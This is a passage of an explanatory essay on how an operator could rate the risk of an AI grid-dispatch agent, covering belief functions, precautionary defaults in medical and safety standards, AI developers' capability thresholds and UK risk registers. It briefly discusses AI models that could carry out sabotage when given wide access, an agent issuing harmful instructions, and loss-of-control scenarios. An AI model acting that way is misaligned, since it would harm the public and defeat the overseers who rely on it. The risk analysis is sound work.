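If the remainders represent belief that there will be no catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and the experts partly contradict each other. Multiplying their figures gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement on a catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The conflict is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief in a catastrophe is 0.03/0.71 = 0.042. Plausibility is the same because no ignorance remains. Under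 Ron Yager's rule, the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief stays at 0.03 and plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

| What the rest means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
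| Certainty against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, in which the analyst takes the geometric mean of each part of the triplets and rescales the results so they add up to 1. For [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], the first number in the combined triplet is about 0.17, four times the result from Dempster's rule.

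The choice matters much more at low probabilities. The three grid experts in the earlier example put the chance of a blackout at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 21% if the rest of each expert's probability is assigned to ignorance, but 0.00025% if it is assigned to there being no blackout. The second figure is about 80,000 times lower and far below any of the three estimates, because the rule then treats every estimate below 50% as evidence against a blackout. But an expert who gives a national blackout a 20% chance is warning of a serious risk. Logarithmic pooling gives 1.3%, the same as the geometric mean of odds, and is the better choice here because the three experts have discussed the same tests.

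### Can people 250 times apart share the same belief?

According to Lohn, the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's project gave a probability of 25% and the sceptical group gave 0.1%. Lohn shows that the two groups could still have the same belief despite this 250-fold gap.

| Group | Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
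| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

With these triplets, the groups would agree that there is very little evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against one. Debating the case for catastrophe would therefore not address their disagreement.

Nobody asked the groups for triplets, and Lohn does not claim that these were their real views. Their statements in the project suggest that their beliefs differed too. The concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving others to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on long theoretical arguments, which might mean that the two groups handled ignorance differently.

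### Turning a triplet back into a probability

Lohn calculates the probabilities in the table as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. This works for the die if the three visible faces are a fair sample of all six. It fails for the expert who is 15% certain of a catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, because 0.15/(0.15 + 0) gives a 100% probability of catastrophe. A triplet of [0.001, 0, 0.999] would also give 100%, and complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1], gives zero divided by zero.

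Cobb and Shenoy (2003), in *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models*, reject this kind of conversion for much the same reasons and compare two others. The more popular one, which Philippe Smets developed, splits ignorance evenly among the possible outcomes, so the probability is C + I/2 when there are two. Cobb and Shenoy prefer the other, which divides the plausibility of the event by the sum of the plausibilities of all the outcomes, because it is consistent with Dempster's rule.

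| Triplet | C/(C + N) | Even split | Relative plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 33% | 42% | 44% |
| Expert: [0.15, 0, 0.85] | 100% | 57.5% | 54.1% |
| Sceptical group: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.1% | 25% | 33% |
| Concerned group: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 25% | 50% | 50% |

Either alternative shrinks the 250-fold gap between the groups to a factor of two or less. Lohn's general point still holds, because other triplets can produce the gap. With an even split, [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] gives 0.1% and [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499] gives 25%. But the sceptics would then be claiming almost no ignorance, whereas in Lohn's version they were half ignorant. So what the groups disagree about depends on the formula.

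The even split is not neutral either, because it depends on how many outcomes the form lists. Someone who knows nothing about a national blackout would have to give it 50% if the form listed only "blackout" and "no blackout", but 33% if it listed no outage, a local outage and a national blackout. Survey answers can also depend on the number of options.

### Zadeh's paradox

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh found a case in which Dempster's rule seems to give an absurd answer. One doctor gives a patient a 99% probability of meningitis and a 1% probability of a brain tumour. Another gives concussion 99% and a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the other 0.9999 is conflict. The rule discards the conflict and divides by the weight that remains, so belief in a tumour becomes 0.0001/0.0001 = 1, or certainty, even though both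 doctors thought a tumour very unlikely. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) points out that the answer would still be 1 whatever small positive probabilities the doctors gave the tumour.

Yager's rule gives a belief of 0.0001 and leaves 0.9999 as ignorance. This looks more sensible, but Sentz and Ferson note that it can also seem odd because the belief is much lower than either doctor's own figure.

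Defenders of Dempster's rule can blame the inputs. The first doctor gave concussion a probability of zero and the second gave meningitis zero, so if both are right, only a tumour is left. If each doctor had given the other's diagnosis a 0.1% chance, lowering their own from 99% to 98.9%, the probability of a tumour would drop to about 5%. If the analyst instead treated each doctor as 90% reliable, belief in a tumour would be about 1%, and meningitis and concussion would get about 47% each. *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013) considers Zadeh's criticism convincingly answered, but *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that discounting does not repair the rule when the conflict remains high, and that there is no theoretical way to know beforehand whether to trust the result.

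Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, propose a stricter test. Two sources can be combined only if both could be describing the same population without contradicting each other about any member. If one source puts 15% of a population in a category and another puts 20% there, they cannot both be right, so they fail the test, as do Lohn's two fully certain experts. The test seems too strict for expert judgement, since there would be little need to combine the judgements of experts who agreed exactly. But the paradox is a good reason to examine how the sources conflict before accepting a combined figure, and an analyst should never enter a zero for something that is merely unlikely.

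Researchers are still proposing replacement rules, as in Aragão and Alcântara's *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem* (2024). Lohn acknowledges that having several rules that give different and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming.

### Pearl's criticism

The computer scientist Judea Pearl objected to belief as a measure, as well as to the rules for combining beliefs. In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990), he interprets belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim, rather than the probability that the claim is true. An engineer deciding whether to replace a part usually wants to know how likely it is to be faulty, not how likely it is to be provably faulty.

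Pearl illustrates the problem with an example. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter will guess which by tossing a coin. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right, so Paul's chance of winning is 50%. But while the filling is unknown, neither heads nor tails would guarantee a win, so his belief in winning is zero. Once he learns the filling, whether it is ham or turkey, his belief rises to 50%, because one side of the coin would then guarantee a win. Someone who made decisions on this basis would pay for useless information, and could repeatedly lose money to anyone selling it.

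The gap between belief and plausibility can also disappear without good reason. In a well-known puzzle, one of three prisoners, each equally likely, has been found guilty, and a jailer tells the first that the second is innocent. The first prisoner's chance of being guilty is now anywhere from 0 to 1/2, depending on how the jailer chooses whom to name when both of the others are innocent. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2 for both the belief and the plausibility that the first prisoner is guilty, even though nobody has learned how the jailer chooses. Pearl concludes that the gap does not measure ignorance, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use it for that purpose on an assessment form.

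The theory cannot represent some common kinds of partial knowledge. If an analyst knows only that each of two events has a 50% chance, no set of beliefs can express exactly that. The operator's two safeguards are a similar case, since the tests measured each one's failure rate but not how the failures are linked. A plain interval can express this kind of knowledge.

Lohn quotes Pearl's remark that belief functions "offer a rich language" for describing evidence. But in the next sentence, Pearl says that the methods for combining the evidence into a basis for decisions cannot use this richness, and that simpler methods challenge them. Pearl thought belief functions might be useful for gathering evidence, provided that the analyst converts that evidence into an ordinary probability before making a decision.

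### The Bayesian reply

People who treat the probability of an AI catastrophe as a degree of belief, as Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* does, can object that the number already includes ignorance, so recording it separately would add nothing. For the die, the probability of a star is 1/6 + 3/6 × *s*, where *s* is the chance that an unseen face has a star. Someone who puts *s* at 1/3 gets a probability of 1/3, half of which comes from faces nobody has seen.

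Decisions also seem to need a single number. If a bet costs 30 cents and pays €1 for a star, a belief of 1/6 and a plausibility of 4/6 do not show whether to take it. The operator likewise has to switch the agent on or leave it off, and either choice implies a view about the risk unless the operator uses a decision rule designed for sets of probabilities.

This is a strong argument for having a probability, but a weaker one for recording only that probability. The operator's earlier figure of 2% combined a 90% chance that the agent was sound with a 10% chance of a hidden flaw. Both are ordinary Bayesian probabilities, and the form could record them alongside the 2%. *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, a post whose author supports quantifying uncertainty, argues that the probability that a bridge will collapse differs structurally from someone's 15% for an AI catastrophe.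 A form with a single box would record both in the same way, without showing this difference.

Belief and plausibility are also harder to check than probabilities. An expert who gives every event a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 can never be wrong. Lohn admits that belief and plausibility estimates may be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had less practice making them, but argues that their main purpose is to help people understand and communicate risk. That aim is reasonable, but it means the grid operator should judge the format by whether readers understand it.

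### How the grid form would read

Suppose the operator is still 90% confident that the agent is sound, with a risk of 0.01% in that case, but no longer trusts its guess that a flawed agent has a risk of 20%. The risk from a flawed agent could then be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall risk is at least 0.9 × 0.01% = 0.009%, and at most that plus the 10% chance that the agent is flawed, or about 10%. The older, thoroughly studied system has a risk of about 2%, and its long record supports a range of 1.5 to 2.5%.

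| Format | New AI agent | Older system |
|---|---|---|
| One band | 1 to 5% | 1 to 5% |
| Interval | 0.009 to 10% | 1.5 to 2.5% |
| Band with evidence rating | 1 to 5%, low confidence | 1 to 5%, high confidence |
| Belief and plausibility | 0.009% and 10% | 1.5% and 2.5% |

The agent's band in the first and third rows still depends on the 20% guess, but the interval and the belief and plausibility figures do not. Belief and plausibility match the ends of the interval because the operator has not combined conflicting sources. Once it does, they may no longer be limits on the probability, as Lohn warns, so a form that uses them should name the combination rule. For a single assessment like this one, the interval gives the same information and is easier to explain.

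A reviewer who sees only "1 to 5%" can accept it or object. Given the interval and the reasoning behind it, the reviewer can also fill in the operator's missing figure. The earlier guess of 20% again gives a total of about 2%, while 1% gives 0.11%, which is in the lowest band. The reviewer can also ask what supports the 90%, since most of the case for the agent depends on it. If a good test raises it to 99%, the upper end of the interval falls from 10% to about 1%, and next year's form will show the improvement.

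The upper end of the interval should not determine the rating by itself. It is high for any harm that nobody has investigated, including absurd ones, and an operator that ran no tests would have to set it at 100%. The reviewer should therefore ask what justifies each end and which test would narrow the interval most.

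## Should the form fall back on a cautious default?

With an interval of 0.009 to 10%, the operator still has to decide what to do about the agent. Some harms are so poorly understood that nobody could defend even an interval. The form's designer can prepare for these cases by setting a precautionary default. This is a rule that specifies a cautious entry or action when nobody can estimate a probability. The table applies five such rules to the dispatch agent, for which the operator's best estimate was 2%.

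| Default | What the operator does | Result for the dispatch agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the harm | Enters a probability of 100% | above 25% |
| Severity alone | Leaves likelihood out of the rating | catastrophic |
| Top of the credible range | Enters the highest probability the evidence allows | 10%, so "5 to 25%" |
| Safety margin | Multiplies the best estimate, here by ten | 20%, so "5 to 25%" |
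| Capability threshold | Starts agreed controls once the system can do a certain thing | controls start when the agent can issue instructions without approval |

A default that assumes the harm will occur, or rates it by severity alone, leaves out anything the operator knows about likelihood. Taking the top of a range or adding a margin requires an initial estimate, so neither helps an assessor who has none. A capability threshold requires someone to judge beforehand which abilities are dangerous.

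### The 100% rule for medical software

Medical device makers have had such a default since 2006. That year's edition of IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical device software, required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability of malfunction wherever a malfunction could create a hazard. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for manufacturers, quotes the reason given in the standard: engineers had not agreed on how to calculate the probability of software failure with traditional statistics.

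The difficulty comes from the way software fails. ISO (2020), the international standards body, distinguishes random faults from systematic ones in its guidance on medical device risks. Random faults, such as corrosion in a circuit, often have a measurable rate. A systematic fault is a mistake that someone built in, and it stays hidden until a particular combination of inputs or conditions triggers it. For example, if a programmer hasn't decided what happens when a database is full, the software works normally until the database fills up. ISO advises manufacturers to focus on preventing systematic faults instead of estimating their risk.

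The 100% rule caused trouble when manufacturers applied it to their risk ratings. Suppose a program might display the wrong medication. If the error is assumed to be certain, only an alert nurse or a patient who tolerates the drug can prevent an injury, and the Johner Institute puts the probability of harm at anywhere from 1% to just under 100%. Few manufacturers could call that acceptable. The problem was worst for standalone software, which has no hardware to catch the error.

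Georg Heidenreich, who followed the discussions in the standards committee, said that the 100% probability of failure was only ever meant for safety classification. IEC 62304 sorts software into three classes by how badly a failure could injure someone, and the higher classes require more thorough development and testing. The assumption makes sense there because it stops manufacturers from avoiding the strict class by claiming that their software rarely fails. A 2015 amendment made this explicit. Manufacturers still assume that the software fails when choosing its class, but they may use more realistic probabilities when estimating risk.

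As a rule of thumb, the Johner Institute thinks that carefully developed and tested new software should fail in at most 1 in 100 uses. At that rate, a device used a thousand times a year could still fail ten times. The consultancy also argues that a single successful test refutes the default figure of 100%. That objection would hold if the 100% were an estimate, but it is a placeholder for an unknown probability.

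### When nobody can estimate the probability

The ISO guidance has a clause on probabilities that are hard to estimate, and BIS's *IS/ISO/TR 24971* (2020), the Indian edition, reproduces it in full. The guidance is still current, and Singapore Standards eShop's *Medical devices* (2020) lists it as confirmed without changes in 2025. The clause's examples include software failure, sabotage, and new hazards that scientists do not yet understand well, and an AI agent could fall under all three.

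A manufacturer should rate a risk by severity alone only as a last resort. If it doubts its probability estimate, it can first try to give a broad range or show that the probability is no worse than some value. If it can do neither, it judges the risk by severity and looks for controls that prevent the dangerous situation or stop it from causing harm. If neither kind of control is possible, it should make the harm less severe. ISO also wants manufacturers to set their criteria for accepting risks before the assessment, including risks they can rate only by severity, so that an inconvenient result cannot influence the criteria.

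The clause does not explain how a severity rating fits into a risk matrix. Agent J, who was updating a company's procedures for medical software, raised this problem on a forum for quality managers. The company scored severity and probability from 1 to 5, but related guidance said to consider software errors by severity alone. Agent J asked whether the company should then read its chart as if the probability were at the maximum, at the minimum or somewhere in between. The grid operator would face the same question, because a blackout would score 5 on its form at the minimum probability and 25 at the maximum.

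### Splitting the probability in two

The guidance also has a less drastic option. The manufacturer can write the probability of harm as

P = P₁ × P₂

where P₁ is the probability that a dangerous situation arises and P₂ is the probability that this situation leads to harm. If only one of them is unknown, the manufacturer can set it to 1 and keep its estimate of the other.

In ISO's example, the insulation on a wire inside a device cracks (0.01) and falls off (0.1), and the user switches the device on (0.1) and then removes the cover (0.1), so P₁ is 1 in 100,000. The chance that the exposed wire then kills the user is 1 in 1,000, which makes the probability of death 1 in 100 million. On ISO's illustrative five-step scale, this is "improbable", the lowest step. If the manufacturer knew nothing about P₁ and set it to 1, the probability of death would be 1 in 1,000, which is "frequent", the highest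 step.

So the rule can move a risk across the entire scale, but BIS describes two cases where it is useful. If the known half is so small that the risk is negligible even with the other half at 1, the manufacturer can stop there. If the known half is so large that the risk clearly needs reducing, the manufacturer can start reducing it. In between, the rule isn't enough, and the manufacturer has to find out more about the unknown half.

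The grid operator can apply this to its event tree, where the agent's behaviour is the part it understands least. If it assumes that the agent will issue a harmful instruction, and keeps its estimates for the limits, the controllers and the spread of the disturbance, the blackout risk is 1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.5%. If a shared data feed can disable both safeguards, the risk is 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25, or about 11%. To keep the risk in the lowest band whatever the agent does, the operator needs separate feeds and limits that fail less than 4% of the time.

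Even a probability of 1 is not always the worst case, because the failure could happen more than once. A systematic fault can recur whenever the same conditions do. If the agent issued ten harmful instructions in five years and each had an independent 0.5% chance of causing a blackout, the chance of at least one blackout would be 4.9%. The operator therefore also has to assume a number of failures, or make sure it switches the agent off after the first one.

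### Rigor in place of a failure rate

Industrial safety engineers use IEC 61508 to deal with systematic faults. It is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controls that shut down an overheating reactor vessel. It has four safety integrity levels, each with a limit on how often a safety function may fail. The table shows these limits for functions that run continuously, and how long a function would have to run without failure to demonstrate each limit at 95% confidence. The figures come from *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015).

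| Level | Failures per hour must be below | Failure-free hours needed | In years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 |

These hours follow from the rule of three. The lowest band on the grid form, below 0.2% in five years, equals a rate below about 5 in 100 million per hour, which is within the range for level 3.

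Software takes on the level of the safety function it helps to perform. The standard recommends development methods, and the recommendations become stricter as the level rises, but it does not require anyone to show that the software meets the limit. ISO's guidance for medical devices similarly says that development should be more rigorous when the consequences are worse and the protection outside the software is weaker. Both rest on the assumption that careful work leaves fewer faults, which is very plausible but does not establish how many remain.

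Ladkin and Littlewood find the arrangement odd. They argue that the software inherits a reliability requirement and that its developers should have to demonstrate that it meets this requirement. They know of very few cases where anyone has done so adequately. They are just as critical of developers who only count trouble-free hours. Calculating reliability from those hours is valid only if future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones. In one case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals, but it stopped working as intended soon after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

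An AI supplier could collect 30 million hours within a year by running 3,400 copies of an agent, but it would struggle to show that the agent would receive the same inputs on another country's grid. Development rigor is also harder to specify for an AI agent than for ordinary software, because the agent's behaviour comes from training and no engineer can review it line by line. The approach suits the automatic limits better, because they can be simple, conventional equipment. The operator could require the limits to meet level 3 while assuming the worst about the agent.

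### Safety margins and capability thresholds for AI

The EU's Code of Practice applies both a margin and a threshold to general-purpose models. Measure 4.1 requires providers to define capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. For the four risks always on the Code's list, such as large-scale cyber attacks, providers cannot replace the tiers with another kind of criterion. The safety margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, for tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and for safeguards that people circumvent or switch off. If the risk is still unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the provider to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess it again. The text in Zacherl's edition requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and sets no size for it, so two providers with the same test results could reach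 opposite decisions.

A fixed number would not necessarily be better, because setting a margin also requires estimating how wrong the assessment might be. Anthropic's earlier policy included a sixfold buffer, meant to make its tests give warning well before a larger model became dangerous. In 2024 the company reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions (Anthropic (2026), a history of the policy).

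Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds.

| A model crosses the threshold if it can | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its existing filters, access controls and security, or improve them |
| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on the likeliest threats |
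| Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, because people rely on it and give it wide access | Report on its abilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk |
| Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Strengthen security and monitoring, and publish externally reviewed reports |

None of these definitions includes a numerical probability, so Anthropic can apply them without forecasting a catastrophe. The next step does involve likelihood, because Anthropic recommends that, for the two weapons thresholds, every developer make a strong argument that its models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if its competitors ignore them.

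A threshold can also discourage a company from admitting that it has reached it. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that it would pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company rewrote the policy partly because the expensive consequences of crossing a threshold gave it an incentive not to declare one crossed. They regret the loss of the implied pause but think honesty is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow.

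Tests do not always settle the question either. Also in February, Anthropic said that one of its research thresholds was becoming harder to rule out, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published the sabotage report it had promised for models that do. This seems the right way to treat a borderline case. If a protective step is fairly easy, the company can take it without waiting to find out whether the model has crossed the threshold.

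OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds too, and one of them took effect in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive this designation, which required stronger safeguards but did not rule out a release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new precautionary monitoring at about 20% and reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework itself.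 Because a company can change its own threshold as a model approaches it, such a threshold is weaker than one in a standard or a law.

### Weak and strong precaution

All these defaults are versions of an older idea in environmental law, the precautionary principle. Under its weak form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This form rules out one bad argument for doing nothing but does not oblige anyone to act.

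The strong form of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists, says that people should take precautions against a threatened harm even if cause and effect are not fully established, and that those behind an activity must make the case that it is safe. Entering 100% until the operator proves otherwise is a strong precaution of this kind. The Code of Practice is much closer to the weak form. Its signatories recognise the importance of the principle where scientific data are lacking, but the recital adds only that they should therefore consider current trends in development and adoption when they identify risks.

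The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strong form but has defended a version for catastrophes since the mid-2000s. In his version, if the worst case is catastrophic and regulators cannot give it a reliable probability, they should take special measures against it, while counting the costs and dangers of those measures. On a modest reading, this only means that regulators should not ignore a huge harm because it is unlikely. A more protective reading adds a margin, much as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the average loss. Where regulators know nothing about the probabilities, Sunstein is willing in some cases to use maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome.

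### Objections to precaution

Sunstein objects to the strong form mainly because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Human controllers could also cause a national blackout, and an agent that reacts faster might prevent one. An operator that must avoid any option that might lead to a blackout can neither switch the agent on nor leave it off. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for instance, Germany closed its nuclear plants sooner than planned, which removed one danger but prolonged the use of coal, whose smoke also kills people.

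The answer is to apply the same test to every option and compare them. Human control has a long record, while the agent's risk could be anywhere in a wide range. The operator can also end a delay at any time but cannot undo a blackout. These are good reasons to begin with a supervised trial, though they would be weaker if the existing system were failing, because each month of delay would then cause serious harm.

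Another objection is that anybody can imagine a path from almost any activity to a catastrophe. The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that this includes precautions, so if mere possibility is enough, the principle also rules out its own remedies. Defenders answer that a harm must first meet some minimum standard of evidence. The European Commission took this view in 2000, asking regulators to begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, keep precautions proportionate and review them as knowledge improves. For the operator, a reasonable standard would be a written path to the harm in which every step is possible with the access the system really has. A spelling checker with no connection to the grid would fail it. Applying this standard still requires a rough judgement of likelihood, but it is much easier to judge whether a path exists than whether the probability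 is 0.1% or 1%.

Vast harms that pass this test can still dominate every decision, as in Pascal's mugging, and a default of 100% makes this far worse. If an assessor entered a probability of 1 for human extinction, the expected loss would be about eight billion lives, which would outweigh any estimated risk. An assessor should therefore never add a default value to real estimates, and the form should mark it as a default so that nobody else does. Regulators sometimes disregard any risk below a fixed level, such as one in a million. That works for chemicals with measured effects, but it requires a probability estimate, which assessors don't have for these AI harms.

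### Rating the grid agent and two smaller systems

If every harm has a probability of one, likelihood no longer helps set priorities. How much this matters depends on which systems the operator is comparing. Suppose it also wants a chatbot for questions about bills and a tool that summarises overnight fault reports for the controllers. The chatbot could at worst cause some wrong payments, but the summary tool could leave out a warning that might have prevented a blackout. The scores below multiply severity by likelihood, and a score of 10 or more still goes to the board.

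| System | Severity | Score with estimated likelihood | Rating by severity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing chatbot | 1 | 5 (likelihood 5) | minor |
| Summary tool | 5 | 5 (likelihood 1) | catastrophic |
| Dispatch agent | 5 | 5 to 20, depending on the estimate | catastrophic |

Rating by severity means the board will examine the dispatch agent even if an optimistic engineer would have ticked the lowest band, and nobody has to defend a number that has no evidence behind it. It also means the chatbot's frequent mistakes no longer give it the same score as a possible blackout.

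The summary tool gets the same rating as an agent that controls power stations, and if the operator owns thirty such tools, the board will have little time left for the agent. The agent's rating also stays at "catastrophic" whether or not the operator adds a safeguard, such as giving the limits their own data feed, so a manager who cares only about the rating has no reason to pay for one.

Splitting the probability avoids most of this. Suppose the operator assumes that the summary tool is certain to leave out a vital warning. A blackout still requires the control-room alarms to miss the same fault (1%), the automatic limits to fail (10%) and the disturbance to spread (25%), which gives 0.025%, in the lowest band. The same assumption about the dispatch agent gave 0.5% with separate feeds and about 11% with a shared one. The operator can now tell the two systems apart and see how much a separate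 feed lowers the probability, without having estimated how often either system will fail.

A cautious default also gives suppliers a reason to test. If an untested system gets the top rating, testing is the supplier's only way to bring the rating down. With a default of "negligible", a test could only make the rating worse, so a supplier who wants a sale would have a reason not to run one. The operator still has to check the tests carefully, because the supplier gains from any test that makes the system look safe.

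## Can scenarios take the place of likelihoods?

An operator that can't estimate a probability can enter a precautionary default. It can also use a scenario to examine a harm's consequences instead of its likelihood. For example, the operator supposes that the agent has caused a national blackout, works out what would happen next, and checks whether the country could cope.

The assessor first chooses a severe but plausible event, such as a blackout, and traces its consequences, which might include water pumps stopping and phone masts running out of battery. The people in charge of each defence then test whether it would hold. A hospital might discover that its generator has only two days of fuel for a three-day blackout. That finding is useful whether the chance of a blackout is 0.1% or 10%.

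### Worst cases, futures and stress tests

A reasonable worst-case scenario is the worst version of an event that planners still consider plausible. The UK's national risk register consists of these scenarios, as does the government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which covers threats such as epidemics.

An exploratory future describes a whole world some years ahead instead of a single event. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five of these in *Advanced AI* to help governments make decisions about AI under deep uncertainty, when nobody knows or can agree on the probabilities. In one group of their pathways, AI capabilities stop improving.

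Banks and insurers use stress tests, which apply a specified shock to an organisation and usually have a pass mark. In 2009 the US Federal Reserve tested the country's 19 largest banks against the same hypothetical recession and calculated whether each would have enough capital left to keep lending. Ten fell short, by about $75 billion in total. A bank can also run the test in reverse, by assuming it has failed and asking what could have caused the failure.

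In 2015 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published a stress-test scenario in which hackers shut down part of the US power grid. *UK Govt. Warns on Growing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), a blog post, quotes the details: 93 million people lose power in 15 states and Washington DC, deaths rise as health and safety systems fail, and ports close. Lloyd's estimated the cost to the US economy at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

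| Type | What the assessor describes | Question for the grid operator |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable worst case | One severe event | Could the country cope with three days without power? |
| Exploratory future | The world in several years' time | Would the safety plan still work if most grids ran on AI? |
| Stress test | A shock with fixed numbers and a pass mark | Could the controllers restore supply within five days? |

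None of these scenarios requires a probability, but their users often add one. Lloyd's considered its blackout scenario likely enough to fall within the one-in-200-year range of events that insurers have to withstand. The UK government gives each scenario in its risk register a likelihood band.

### Where the UK government puts AI

The 2026 register contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. The UK government writes each worst case "after excluding highly unlikely extremes" and asks panels from industry, charities, universities and local bodies to challenge the results.

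The register's likelihood bands apply only to acute risks, which are distinct events, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, that need an emergency response. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, like climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Chronic risks are long-term problems that gradually damage the economy, security or way of life.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in 2025, covers 26 such risks and does not score their likelihood. Officials considered probabilistic assessment less effective for problems that last for years and affect many systems at once. They reviewed the evidence on each risk, used existing scenarios or held workshops to imagine how it might develop, and mapped how it could interact with other risks.

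They recommend a similar exercise to businesses and local planners. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short scenarios in which they combine. In the government's example, criminals use AI to design better ransomware while a shortage of skilled staff leaves firms unable to defend themselves. The group keeps the most challenging scenario, traces its effects from one year ahead to 20 years or more, and chooses three measures to work on first.

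The advice to facilitators is to encourage ideas without rejecting any as too improbable, but also to steer the group away from utopian or dystopian extremes, because the future will "most likely" be a mixture of good and bad. That judgement about likelihood is sensible for planning a department's next decade, but it could lead a group to drop the scenario that a catastrophic risk assessment needs.

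The analysis of AI covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, job losses and an international arms race. It also includes the risk that AI could help people carry out cyber attacks or design biological weapons. It does not cover losing control of AI.

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In his answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) pointed to the chronic risks work and to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which does include such scenarios. He did not say that the next register would include them, and he gave no likelihood or severity for them.

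The new edition, published in July, still lists AI as a chronic risk. Several new entries concern technology, including cyber attacks on water and data infrastructure and a "digital resilience failure" based partly on the global IT outage of July 2024. The UK government says AI makes cyber attacks faster and easier to launch, but none of the significant risks it highlights in its guide begins with an AI system acting outside human control.

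### A suitable method or a missing catastrophe?

Arguably, the government chose the right method, because "AI" is not an event and so has no five-year likelihood to estimate. Much of the harm could build up without a clear starting point, as when grid controllers slowly lose their skills. AI still affects the register's scores, because the officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks such as AI could make it worse. For example, if AI helps attackers, the likelihood of a cyber attack should rise.

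On the other reading, the government has left a possible catastrophe off the matrix that sets priorities, so that catastrophe can't rank above a flood. Local planners such as those in Staffordshire use the same likelihood bands for their own matrices, so they may leave it out too. A separate AI register helps the department that keeps it much more than the people who stock hospitals and organise emergency shelters.

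The first reading is convincing for gradual harms and the second for sudden ones. The government does not have to choose between them, since it treats climate change as a chronic risk and gives heatwaves and floods their own entries. An incident in which AI agents disable a public service would also fit the definition of an acute risk.

Uncertainty is not a good reason to leave such an incident out either. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the UK government put the likelihood of a digital outage anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact from moderate to catastrophic. An AI entry could have equally wide ranges.

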